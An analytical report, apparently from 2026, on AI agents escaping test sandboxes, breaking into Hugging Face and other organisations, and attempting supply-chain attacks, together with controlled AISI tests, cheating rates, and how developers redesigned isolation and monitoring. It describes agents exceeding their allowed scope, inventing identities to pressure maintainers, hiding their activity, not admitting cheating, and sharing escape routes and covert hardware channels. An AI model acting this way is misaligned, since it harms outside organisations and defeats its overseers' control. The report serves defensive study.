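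The Hugging Face intrusion went much further than any known single-agent case. Working as a group may explain part of the difference, because the agents could build on one another's discoveries and continue after individual runs ended. But they also ran on different models from those in the single-agent cases, and some had budgets that lasted for days, so the comparison can't establish how much worse a group makes an intrusion. The single-agent cases do show that an intrusion doesn't require a group.

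### Cases that may be missing

The list depends heavily on what developers look for and choose to report. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, but none of the Indian organisations detected theirs, and neither did the two companies that Anthropic managed to contact in July. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed the January case. A developer that has disclosed several incidents may have had more of them than others, or may just have searched more thoroughly.

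Some disclosures also omit details that outsiders need to compare cases. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* points out that CERT-In does not name the developers or the victims, or say how many records the agents exposed. Some of the Indian incidents may therefore overlap with others already on the list. AI Central reports that OpenAI agents posted 53 images that users had uploaded to public hosting sites, and that the company cannot identify whose they were. A developer may therefore be unable to notify everyone affected, even if it wants to.

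Legal reporting requirements only partly fill the gap in the public record. No US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents (Fortune, 2026). In the European Union, developers of the models classed as riskiest under the AI Act must report serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the German wiki but would not say when, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. Reports that stay confidential also do not add to the public record.

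Two members of the US Congress have pressed OpenAI for more information. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that new evidence pointed to a "more sprawling and significant campaign" by OpenAI's agents than the company had disclosed. Representative Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply to his earlier questions insufficient because it had not released the logs he asked for. Both doubt that the record is complete, but their letters are not independent evidence of further intrusions.

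Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires the number of comparable runs without an incident. Anthropic comes closest to providing a rate. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first review led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 runs include every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, and in many of them the agent probably never had an open connection or solved its task without looking for one. The rate could be far higher among agents that were stuck on their task and had an open connection.

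In the Opus 4.7 case, agents attacked the same real company in four runs of the same exercise. Anthropic does not say how many times it ran that exercise with the internet open, so the attack rate is unknown. It could be 100% if there were only four runs, or 1% if there were 400.

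## Controlled tests, and what sharing adds

Unlike incident reports, tests can show how often agents act out of scope, because researchers know how many runs they started and what they allowed each agent to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published three such counts for hacking tasks. It obtained one by accident, from a test designed to measure something else.

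### 122 runs with the internet on

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into in stages to find a flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents could therefore reach the outside world without escaping from a sandbox, and none tried to break into AISI's other systems.

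On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
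|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The number of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long attempt at a supply-chain attack. Such an attack involves tampering with software that the real target will later install. The agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages directly to people, some of which contained malicious code. A human reviewer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

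OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its scope. That probably encouraged them to look for solutions outside it, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other agents acted out of scope when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

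The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs that broke the rules were therefore not independent, and the 21 per cent rate may be too high for an agent that finds nothing left by others.

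This also weakens the comparison between models. If the ten runs had fallen at random among the 78 runs of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol would have had one or none only about 2 per cent of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference if the runs had been independent. The clean record of the other five models is even weaker evidence, because they had only about nine runs each. A model that acted out of scope in one run out of five would still have a 13 per cent chance of staying in scope for all nine.

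AISI had mixed evidence on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. Anthropic plans its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts.

### The same kind of attack in a simulation

Simulation removes the danger to outsiders, so researchers can repeat a risky situation many times. On 28 September, AISI published a test in which OpenAI models had the chance to carry out a supply-chain attack on simulated targets. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, and the model then proposed an attack on targets outside the scope of the test. It chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities. It used some of these identities to make harmless contributions and post supportive comments, until a simulated reviewer accepted the malicious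 code.

Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits these percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95 per cent confidence intervals would then be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol. On those numbers, Astra would very probably be more likely than Sol to complete an attack under these conditions, but the size of the gap would be uncertain.

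AISI then tried clearer instructions, which limited the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. In some runs, its output included the justification that the attack was not dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking for permission therefore offers little protection when nobody is there to answer. The test didn't measure how often Astra would have stopped if a person had refused.

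AISI considers the main weakness to be that models may notice they are in a simulation and behave differently. It is unclear whether they would behave better because they suspect a test or take more risks because they think nobody can get hurt. The effect may be small, as it was when Anthropic added signs of a real internet to its reruns of Mythos 5, but Astra may respond differently.

The 29.2 per cent rate applies to agents that are stuck, not to hacking tasks in general, because an agent that has just read about a series of failures is already looking for another approach. AISI was also looking for a kind of attack it had already seen. It calls past incidents a valuable basis for tests, but acknowledges that they don't help researchers find failures that no earlier model has shown.

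By contrast, OpenAI found in its own realistic browsing and workplace tests that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including getting around controls. Both findings can be true, because a model may handle ordinary office work more carefully and still attack more often when it is stuck on a hacking task with its classifiers off. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's comparison would get too favourable an impression of Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside findings, although the longer accompanying system card described simulated attacks of this kind.

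### Cheating, and tasks that cannot be solved

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI's broadest count, covers less dramatic behaviour. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules, such as searching the internet for solutions, probing the test software for the answer or attacking a system other than the target. An AI monitor read each agent's reasoning and actions and labelled any attempts to cheat.

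Every model cheated in some of its runs. The Decoder gives the rates from AISI's chart:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It could not rely on the models to report those attempts, because they did not consistently admit what they had done when researchers asked them afterwards. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

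More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests to AISI that the details of training matter as well as ability. The cheating rates are also a poor guide to serious attacks, because a model that rarely cheats may still do something much worse than look up answers. GPT-5.5 cheated in about one run in nine in these tests but completed no supply-chain attack in the September simulation, whereas Sol cheated only slightly more often and did complete some.

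A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The agent working on it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

This case resembles the July runs with faulty prompts and the unsolved ExploitGym tasks. In all of them, agents that could see no intended solution went to unusual lengths to find another. However, these were accidents, and nobody had set up a matching set of solvable tasks with the same working time for comparison.

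To test directly whether impossible tasks increase cheating, researchers would give agents two versions of each task that look the same, one solvable and one not, with equal time and tools. If impossible tasks doubled the cheating rate from 10 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to rate the severity of each action, since the worst actions could become more dangerous even if the average rate stayed the same.

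### What the tests leave out about groups

All three of AISI's counts compare models. None compares agents working alone with agents that can exchange information, or a group running one model with a group running several on the same hacking task. The July runs came closest, because some agents used what others had left on GitHub, but AISI had not planned this and could not control which agents found the material.

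To measure the effect of a group, researchers would need to give isolated and connected agents the same total budget. Otherwise, the group might do better only because it made more attempts. Researchers would then need to repeat the test with copies of one model and with a mixture of models, keeping the number of agents the same.

Without such a test, the best evidence is Wijk and colleagues' judgement that the July message board let agents achieve more than any of them probably could have alone. One of their examples doesn't depend on judging the agents' ability. Some agents set up automatic "trip-wires" that went off when they submitted their answers and sent information about the scorer back to the message board. Other agents on the board could use this information, but an agent working alone could not have, because its run ended when it submitted.

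### A simple calculation

A rough model shows how much sharing could matter. Suppose that 1,200 agents, about the number that used the main message board in July, each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of their sandbox, and that their attempts are independent.

If the agents cannot share, the expected number that get out is 1,200 × 0.001, or 1.2. The chance that every agent fails is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets out is about 70 per cent.

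If any agent that finds a way out tells the others, and all of them use it, the chance that at least one gets out is still 70 per cent, because sharing a finished discovery does not make the first discovery more likely. But once one agent succeeds, all 1,200 do. The expected number that get out is therefore about 839 (1,200 multiplied by the unrounded chance), roughly 700 times as many as without sharing.

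If N agents each have a chance p of success, the expected number that get out is Np without sharing and N × (1 − (1 − p)^N) with full sharing. When p is very small, full sharing multiplies the expected number by almost N. For example, if 1,200 agents each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would raise the expected number from 0.012 to about 14.

With full sharing, either no agents get out or all of them do, so the average of 839 is not a typical result. Without sharing, more than five agents would get out in fewer than 1 case in 500. Sharing does not make the first escape more likely, but once one agent gets out, it lets many more follow.

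### How well the assumptions fit July

The assumption that every agent uses a shared discovery was nearly true of agents that were already on the board. More than 90 per cent of the 533 active agents that Wijk and colleagues examined joined the attack. If each of the other agents had a 90 per cent chance of using a discovery, the expected number of agents out would fall only from 839 to about 755.

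Full adoption fits the wider population less well. About 700 (58 per cent) of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board joined the attack, and at that rate the expected number would be about 490. Some of the others may have finished before the attack began. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board, so fewer than 4 per cent of all its agents took part. Learning of a discovery seems to have mattered more than willingness to use it.

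An agent can also join an attack without succeeding in it, so the 90 per cent figure is good evidence that agents were ready to follow one another, but weaker evidence of how many could have carried out each step themselves.

Independence is harder to defend, because copies of one model tend to try the same things, as Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs did, and to miss the same things. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a blind spot that prevents all its copies from finding the way out, and that each copy otherwise has a 1 in 500 chance. Each agent's overall chance is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 copies gets out drops from 70 to 45 per cent.

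The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that an agent either finds the whole way out or finds nothing, which may understate the importance of sharing. At Hugging Face, different agents completed different steps of the break-in.

Suppose escaping takes two steps, and each agent has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each step. An agent working alone must find both, so its chance of escaping is one in a million, and the chance that at least one of the 1,200 agents escapes is about 0.1 per cent. If agents share each step as they find it, the group needs only one agent to find each, and the chance that at least one escapes rises to 49 per cent. In this version, sharing makes the first escape about 400 times more likely and also lets the others follow.

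| Assumptions, with sharing | Chance that anyone gets out | Expected number out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, all agents use the discovery | 70% | 839 |
| Same, but 90% of the others use it | 70% | 755 |
| One model that may have a blind spot | 45% | 546 |
| Two steps that different agents can find | 49% | 586 |

These figures illustrate the assumptions and do not estimate the danger of any real system. Nobody has measured the 1 in 1,000 chance, and a real group changes its behaviour as it learns. When many agents switch to one promising route, as hundreds did in July, they speed up work on it but leave fewer agents looking for other routes. Shared mistakes can also waste many agents' time.

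### What different models could add

A second model could help a group by finding something that the first cannot. In the blind-spot example, suppose that half of the 1,200 agents run on another model with its own, unrelated 50 per cent chance of a blind spot. The chance that at least one agent gets out rises from 45 to 58 per cent, and the expected number that get out with full sharing rises from 546 to 692. The gain comes entirely from the two models failing for different reasons, so mixing models with the same blind spot would add nothing.

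Models differ in what they can find. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified on the same challenges. AISI found a clearer gap in a December test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol never succeeded.

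A configuration mistake made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network also had no human defenders. These weaknesses make the test a poor guide to attacks on real companies, but they matter less for the comparison if Sol faced the same conditions.

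For a mixed group to be stronger than a group of the same size that runs only on the better model, the weaker model has to find something that the stronger one misses. A large gap in ability doesn't make that happen, and a list of Astra's extra discoveries can't show that it does. The gap matters more when agents share methods, because a weaker model may be able to follow a method that it could not have found. A few agents on a strong model could therefore make many others more dangerous. The Sol agent that repeated the internal research model's break-in in July may have been an example.

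Models may also differ in which actions they will take. Suppose ten agents run separately in AISI's September simulation and attack at the rates AISI found. The chance of at least one supply-chain attack is zero if all ten run on GPT-5.5, 48 per cent if they run on Sol, and 97 per cent if they run on Astra. Replacing one agent with an agent on Astra raises the chance from zero to 29 per cent in the GPT-5.5 group and from 48 to 61 per cent in the Sol group.

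A mixed group is therefore more dangerous than a group of cautious agents, but less dangerous than one made up entirely of the least cautious model. The illustration assumes that agents do not affect one another, which the events of July make doubtful. If one agent's attack produces a working credential, the others can use it without breaking in themselves, and a model that rarely starts an attack may be much more willing to do that.

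A cautious model might also restrain a reckless one. On the July message board, one agent's veto stopped another from emailing a stranger. AISI's tests can't show whether cautious or reckless models have the stronger influence, because they measured each model's willingness to attack without placing it in a mixed group.

The clearest observed contact between different developers' models in these tests came in AISI's July runs, when a Sol agent reused an access token left by another model. That model was probably Mythos 5, the only other one with recorded unsanctioned actions. This single case shows that one developer's model can use what another's has left behind, but it doesn't show how often this would happen or whether two copies of the same model would have done it less readily.

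## Isolation: why it failed and what has replaced it

Agents can share a way out of a sandbox only if they have somewhere to post it. Before July 2026, a single service in OpenAI's test environment gave agents both a place to post and a path to the internet.

### The design before July

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container, a closed-off part of a computer that has its own files but uses the host's operating system. Inside it, an agent could have a command line, a browser and a tool for installing software. OpenAI controlled the network connections separately, so an agent that took over its container would still face another barrier. Some tasks allowed no web access, while others let the agent read web pages through a central service that fetched them under OpenAI's rules.

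Many tasks also needed software packages, which OpenAI provided through the shared package service. Having every container download them from public sites would have required OpenAI to allow many outside connections, and the runs would have depended on those sites staying up. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential for the service.

OpenAI had designed its controls for the risks it expected, including uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with forbidden sites and too little information about which model did what. The risks it names do not include an agent taking over the package service.

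### Why each part gave way

Only the package service's own software decided which requests could cross from the sandbox network to the internet, so a flaw in that software could open a path. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct connection as intended, but they did not cover the route through the package service. The service also stored files and folders that other agents could see, so agents came into contact with each other through it.

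The agents shared a credential, and a server that receives the same login from thousands of agents cannot use that login alone to trace an action to a particular run or give one agent fewer rights than the others. This made it harder for OpenAI to meet its aim of knowing which model had done what. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but by 9 July agents had obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. They failed to get administrator rights with these tokens but got those rights another way on 13 July.

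The July repairs also fixed only the weaknesses that OpenAI knew about. Agents then used one new flaw to reach the internet, another to replace a trusted container image and a third to run code inside the service. JFrog, which makes the service, lists eight vulnerabilities in its release notes (Willison, 2026).

Suppose a service has eight flaws and agents have a 10 per cent chance of finding each one in a given week. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. If the developer fixes one flaw, the chance is still 52 per cent.

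Finally, OpenAI separated runs from one another but let them use storage that remained after a run ended, so agents on a different model could still find the stolen signing key on 19 July. To keep them out, OpenAI would have had to replace the key as well as delete the false administrator accounts.

### How one shared service can cancel several layers

Engineers use several layers of defence so that one failure does not let an attacker through. Suppose an agent has to get past a container, a virtual machine and a network control, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a series of tests. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million.

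An agent that takes over a shared service with its own internet connection can bypass all three layers. If the service also has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of an escape is 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.000001), or about 1 in 100. That is about 10,000 times higher than the chance with the three layers alone.

| Defences | Chance of an escape |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, no shared service | 0.0001% (1 in a million) |
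| Three layers, shared service that fails 1 time in 100 | 1.0001% |
| Six layers, same service | 1.0000% |
| One layer, same service | 1.99% |
| Three layers, shared service that fails 1 time in 10,000 | 0.0101% |

With the weak service in place, going from three layers to six makes the environment almost no safer. Making the service a hundred times more reliable makes the whole environment almost a hundred times safer, and removing the service restores the full benefit of the layers.

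The 1 in 100 figures are invented, and real failures are rarely independent. Two layers that run the same software share its flaws, and one wrong setting can open several layers at once. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that opens every layer, the chance of an escape is at least 1 in 1,000, however strong each layer is.

### What OpenAI built instead

On 20 July OpenAI cut off all outbound access for workloads in the affected research environment and required each workload to run in a micro virtual machine, a small simulated computer with its own operating system. Containers on one machine share an operating system, so a flaw in it can expose the whole machine, as happened on 19 July. To escape a virtual machine, an agent also has to break the software that separates the simulated computer from the real one. OpenAI blocked access to the package service and later removed the service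 from the environment.

The design OpenAI published in August requires all high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines. It also puts separate network controls around the sandbox and the cluster of machines that runs it. Workloads can contact only approved destinations, and OpenAI added controls to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads cannot have even indirect internet access, though they may use a service that provides saved web pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can reach, which addresses the weakness that mattered most in July.

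OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a stricter form of isolation that the company calls an "offline world". Agents in training can search, browse and use applications there, but they work with saved content and have no live internet access. They can communicate only with approved agents, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

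OpenAI's offline training environment still has some links to outside networks. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI needs these links to run and monitor its experiments, and relies on several layers of protection to stop agents from using them.

### What Anthropic and Hugging Face changed

The Claude agents' tests were online by mistake, so the agents had not needed to break out of anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

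Anthropic now asks outside testers to run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the tester keeps the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Testers should check these settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. These checks could catch an internet connection left on by mistake or a flaw nobody knew about.

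Some of Anthropic's other rules give an agent fewer reasons to look outside the test environment. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, and their prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed. Prompts should also phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves the connection on, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the agent to think that real websites are part of a simulation.

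Anthropic moved its internal high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation. It also reviewed recent internal tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Its wider security work had begun in April, before the July incidents. Anthropic set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services and required the rest to verify one another's identity. These changes address some of the weaknesses that OpenAI's package service had.

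Hugging Face, by contrast, cannot cut itself off from strangers' files without closing its main business. It closed the routes the agents had used and introduced stricter admission controls on its clusters. Such controls determine which programs may start, and they can refuse one that requests full access to the underlying machine, like the program an agent started on 12 July. As a precaution, the company also began replacing secrets beyond those it knew the agents had taken.

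### What the measures cost

The new isolation slows research. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the intrusion it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, but then had to review each workload separately. Other workloads can fetch live pages only case by case, so researchers have to wait for decisions that the old system did not require.

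Virtual machines use more memory than containers because each runs its own operating system. Without the shared package service, staff have to install packages before a run or build a narrower replacement, and an agent may lack a tool that nobody expected it to need.

OpenAI says that models do not need the live internet for training or for most tests. An offline substitute still takes work to build and maintain, because saved pages go out of date and developers have to simulate how live applications respond. Some tests may also be less realistic offline, which is why the UK's AI Security Institute left internet access on in its July test. A sealed test could make a model look less dangerous than it would be in an attacker's hands.

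Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that cutting AI data centres off from all outside networks would add heavy overhead, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

Security work also takes people away from other projects. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. After the July incidents, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

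### Whether the new isolation has held

OpenAI's first set of improvements, made after the Hugging Face attack, did not stop an agent in a training run from reaching an outside chatbot on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the improvements as insufficient.

This escape was much smaller than the one in July. The agent had only limited internet access, and OpenAI has not reported that it broke into another organisation. As in July, a supporting service passed requests from inside the environment to the outside. This time it was the service that looks up website addresses, and the agent did not even need a zero-day because OpenAI had misconfigured it. OpenAI has since blocked this route in two independent layers and limited lookups to approved addresses.

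OpenAI paused frontier training after the incident and resumed it on 1 October. To test its defences, it had teams of agents try to break through them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes three goals: reaching the live internet, crossing an internal security boundary and communicating between isolated sandboxes. The agents worked on separate copies of OpenAI's research systems and used hundreds of billions of tokens in total. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible vulnerabilities. In some tests, they started outside the sandbox with full control of the host machine.

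The agents found zero-days and ways to escape from virtual machines. Agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged test secrets through the timing of shared hardware, without a network connection or shared files. In most of the communication tests, OpenAI had shown the agents where to look or given them a method, and most of the channels were slow and hard to use. One channel ran through a cache that isolated agents shared in the offline web system, which OpenAI had built to replace live internet access.

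OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat quotes in full, says the agents found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from OpenAI's monitors. This claim covers only routes that the agents could use both easily and undetected, and OpenAI's post describes new paths to the internet that they discovered. The company's confidence therefore depends partly on monitors catching an agent that uses such a path. The result is still encouraging, because these agents knew far more about the defences than an ordinary agent would.

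OpenAI says it used the discoveries to strengthen its systems and now uses large-scale attacks of this kind in deciding whether frontier training can go ahead. One discovery shows how hard it is to keep software fully patched. The agents found a way to exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security risk, but there had been no new release, so users with the latest version were still exposed.

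Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Reports of escape attempts have also continued. In *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, Kovacs (2026) reported on 6 November that an internal OpenAI model had tried to reach the internet after its sandbox's proxy, an intermediary for network traffic, failed. The model wrote its own network code and probed Amazon cloud services. This is further evidence that agents look for another route when a tool breaks, but an attempt does not show that the isolation failed.

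It is too early to conclude that the October version works. The Medicare access took months to come to light, so a few weeks without news of a serious escape is weak evidence that none has happened.

### Isolation or better conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic are changing how they isolate and train their models. The dispute is over how far isolation can be trusted once agents can find zero-days.

The case for relying on isolation is strongest in hacking tests. Testers ask a model to attack something, often after its developer has reduced its refusals, so the model's restraint is a poor safeguard. BTW Media argues that the environment has to remain safe even under these conditions, and that "policy controls cannot carry the full containment burden". Zero-days make patching unreliable, but an agent cannot exploit software it cannot reach, so removing a service protects against its unknown flaws as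 well as its known ones.

Developers can also test isolation by having their best models attack it, whereas a model's good conduct is harder to verify. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misalignment as severe as it later found. A safeguard that relies on the model's judgement also fails when the model reasons its way out of the right conclusion. In Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing its package would be a real attack if the environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

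The first reason to change how agents behave is that useful agents need connections. Even OpenAI's offline world has links to the outside, and its agents found flaws in virtual machines that the company had already hardened. OpenAI expects future models to find vulnerabilities that nobody knows about yet. To rely on isolation, defenders would have to keep finding and closing every important flaw before the models found it.

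Many agents also work on the live internet, where customers want them to use websites and change real files. Isolating these agents enough to prevent every harmful action would also prevent them from doing their work. In the AI Security Institute's July test, agents had permission to use the internet and still acted out of scope. Anthropic says of its own incidents that containment and monitoring do not address why the models acted as they did.

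Some evidence suggests that developers can change this. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and harness from its products, it measured a reduction in misbehavior that could exceed 100-fold in preliminary tests.

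These results show that developers' choices partly determine how agents behave, but not that developers can make agents reliable enough. If 10 per cent of 20,000 agents would try to break into outside systems, a 100-fold reduction would cut the number from 2,000 to 20. In July, hundreds of agents joined in after a few had found a way, so even 20 could be too many if they could share what they found.

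Isolation makes more sense for hacking tests than for agents that work online, because a test's developer can choose what the agent can reach and has reasons to leave the agent's safeguards off. Agents that work online couldn't do their jobs behind a complete barrier, so developers have to rely more on how those agents behave.

Better isolation during training may also improve conduct, because it gives a model fewer chances to learn that breaking out is rewarded, as the internal research model may have done. Better conduct can in turn improve isolation. Anthropic's rules for escape tests require a model that gets out to stop and report it, which gives the developer a chance to close the hole it used before another agent finds it.

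## Monitoring, review and shutdown

The harm an agent can do after escaping its sandbox depends on how soon somebody notices and stops it. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face. The runs continued the first two times, and the third time hacking tests restarted within two days.

### Three missed signals

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow, but agents continued to use both.

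On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Staff traced it to ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, they also found that agents were using the package service as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

On 5 July, staff investigating the package service's outage found that an intruder had administrator rights over the service, and they took it offline. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed, although other staff had identified it eight days earlier. They also did not understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

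| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Message-board use and disallowed internet access | No action reported | 55 |
| 27 June | Port sweep by ExploitGym agents | Let the run continue | 23 |
| 5 July | Takeover of the package service | Rebuilt the service and restarted hacking tests on 7 July | 15 |

The last column counts to the day when OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and cut off the research environment's outbound access.

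Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so ordinary security alerts are hard to interpret. A port sweep that would be alarming from an office computer could be part of an agent's task in ExploitGym. The agents' written reasoning could have shown whether the activity was part of the task, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on its employees' use of models for coding, not on research runs. OpenAI adds that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team that finds a compromised server will repair it but may not ask what the model has learned.

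The signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. That excuse is weakest for 5 July, when staff knew enough to cancel the agents' credentials. The tests still restarted after repairs that dealt only with the weaknesses staff had found.

Acting on the May signal could have had the largest effect, because closing the message board and the internet route then might have changed both what the internal research model learned in training and what its agents could reach.

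### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face uses language models to sort records from its security systems and pick out those that deserve attention. The company recognised the break-in by putting several signals together, as no single record had revealed it.

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That suggests it did so around the end of the weekend of 11 and 12 July, after the attack had peaked. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests weekend cover had been a weakness.

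While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from the hijacked machine on Modal, according to the timeline quoted by Schneier on Security. Hugging Face says AI agents then helped it analyse the recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried this analysis with leading commercial models, which staff accessed through the providers' servers. The work required them to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

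Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to check it, before they need it. It does not conclude that providers should drop their filters. Providers could also approve trusted investigators in advance, but a company that has just found an intruder has little time to apply for approval.

### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week after the event, as Forlini notes.

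OpenAI's response began on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions on the package service. The alert did not concern Hugging Face. The agents making the requests were using the signing key that earlier agents had left behind. If these later agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken longer to discover what the earlier ones had done.

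During the investigation, OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials that agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. According to Willison's summary, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation, which supported the match.

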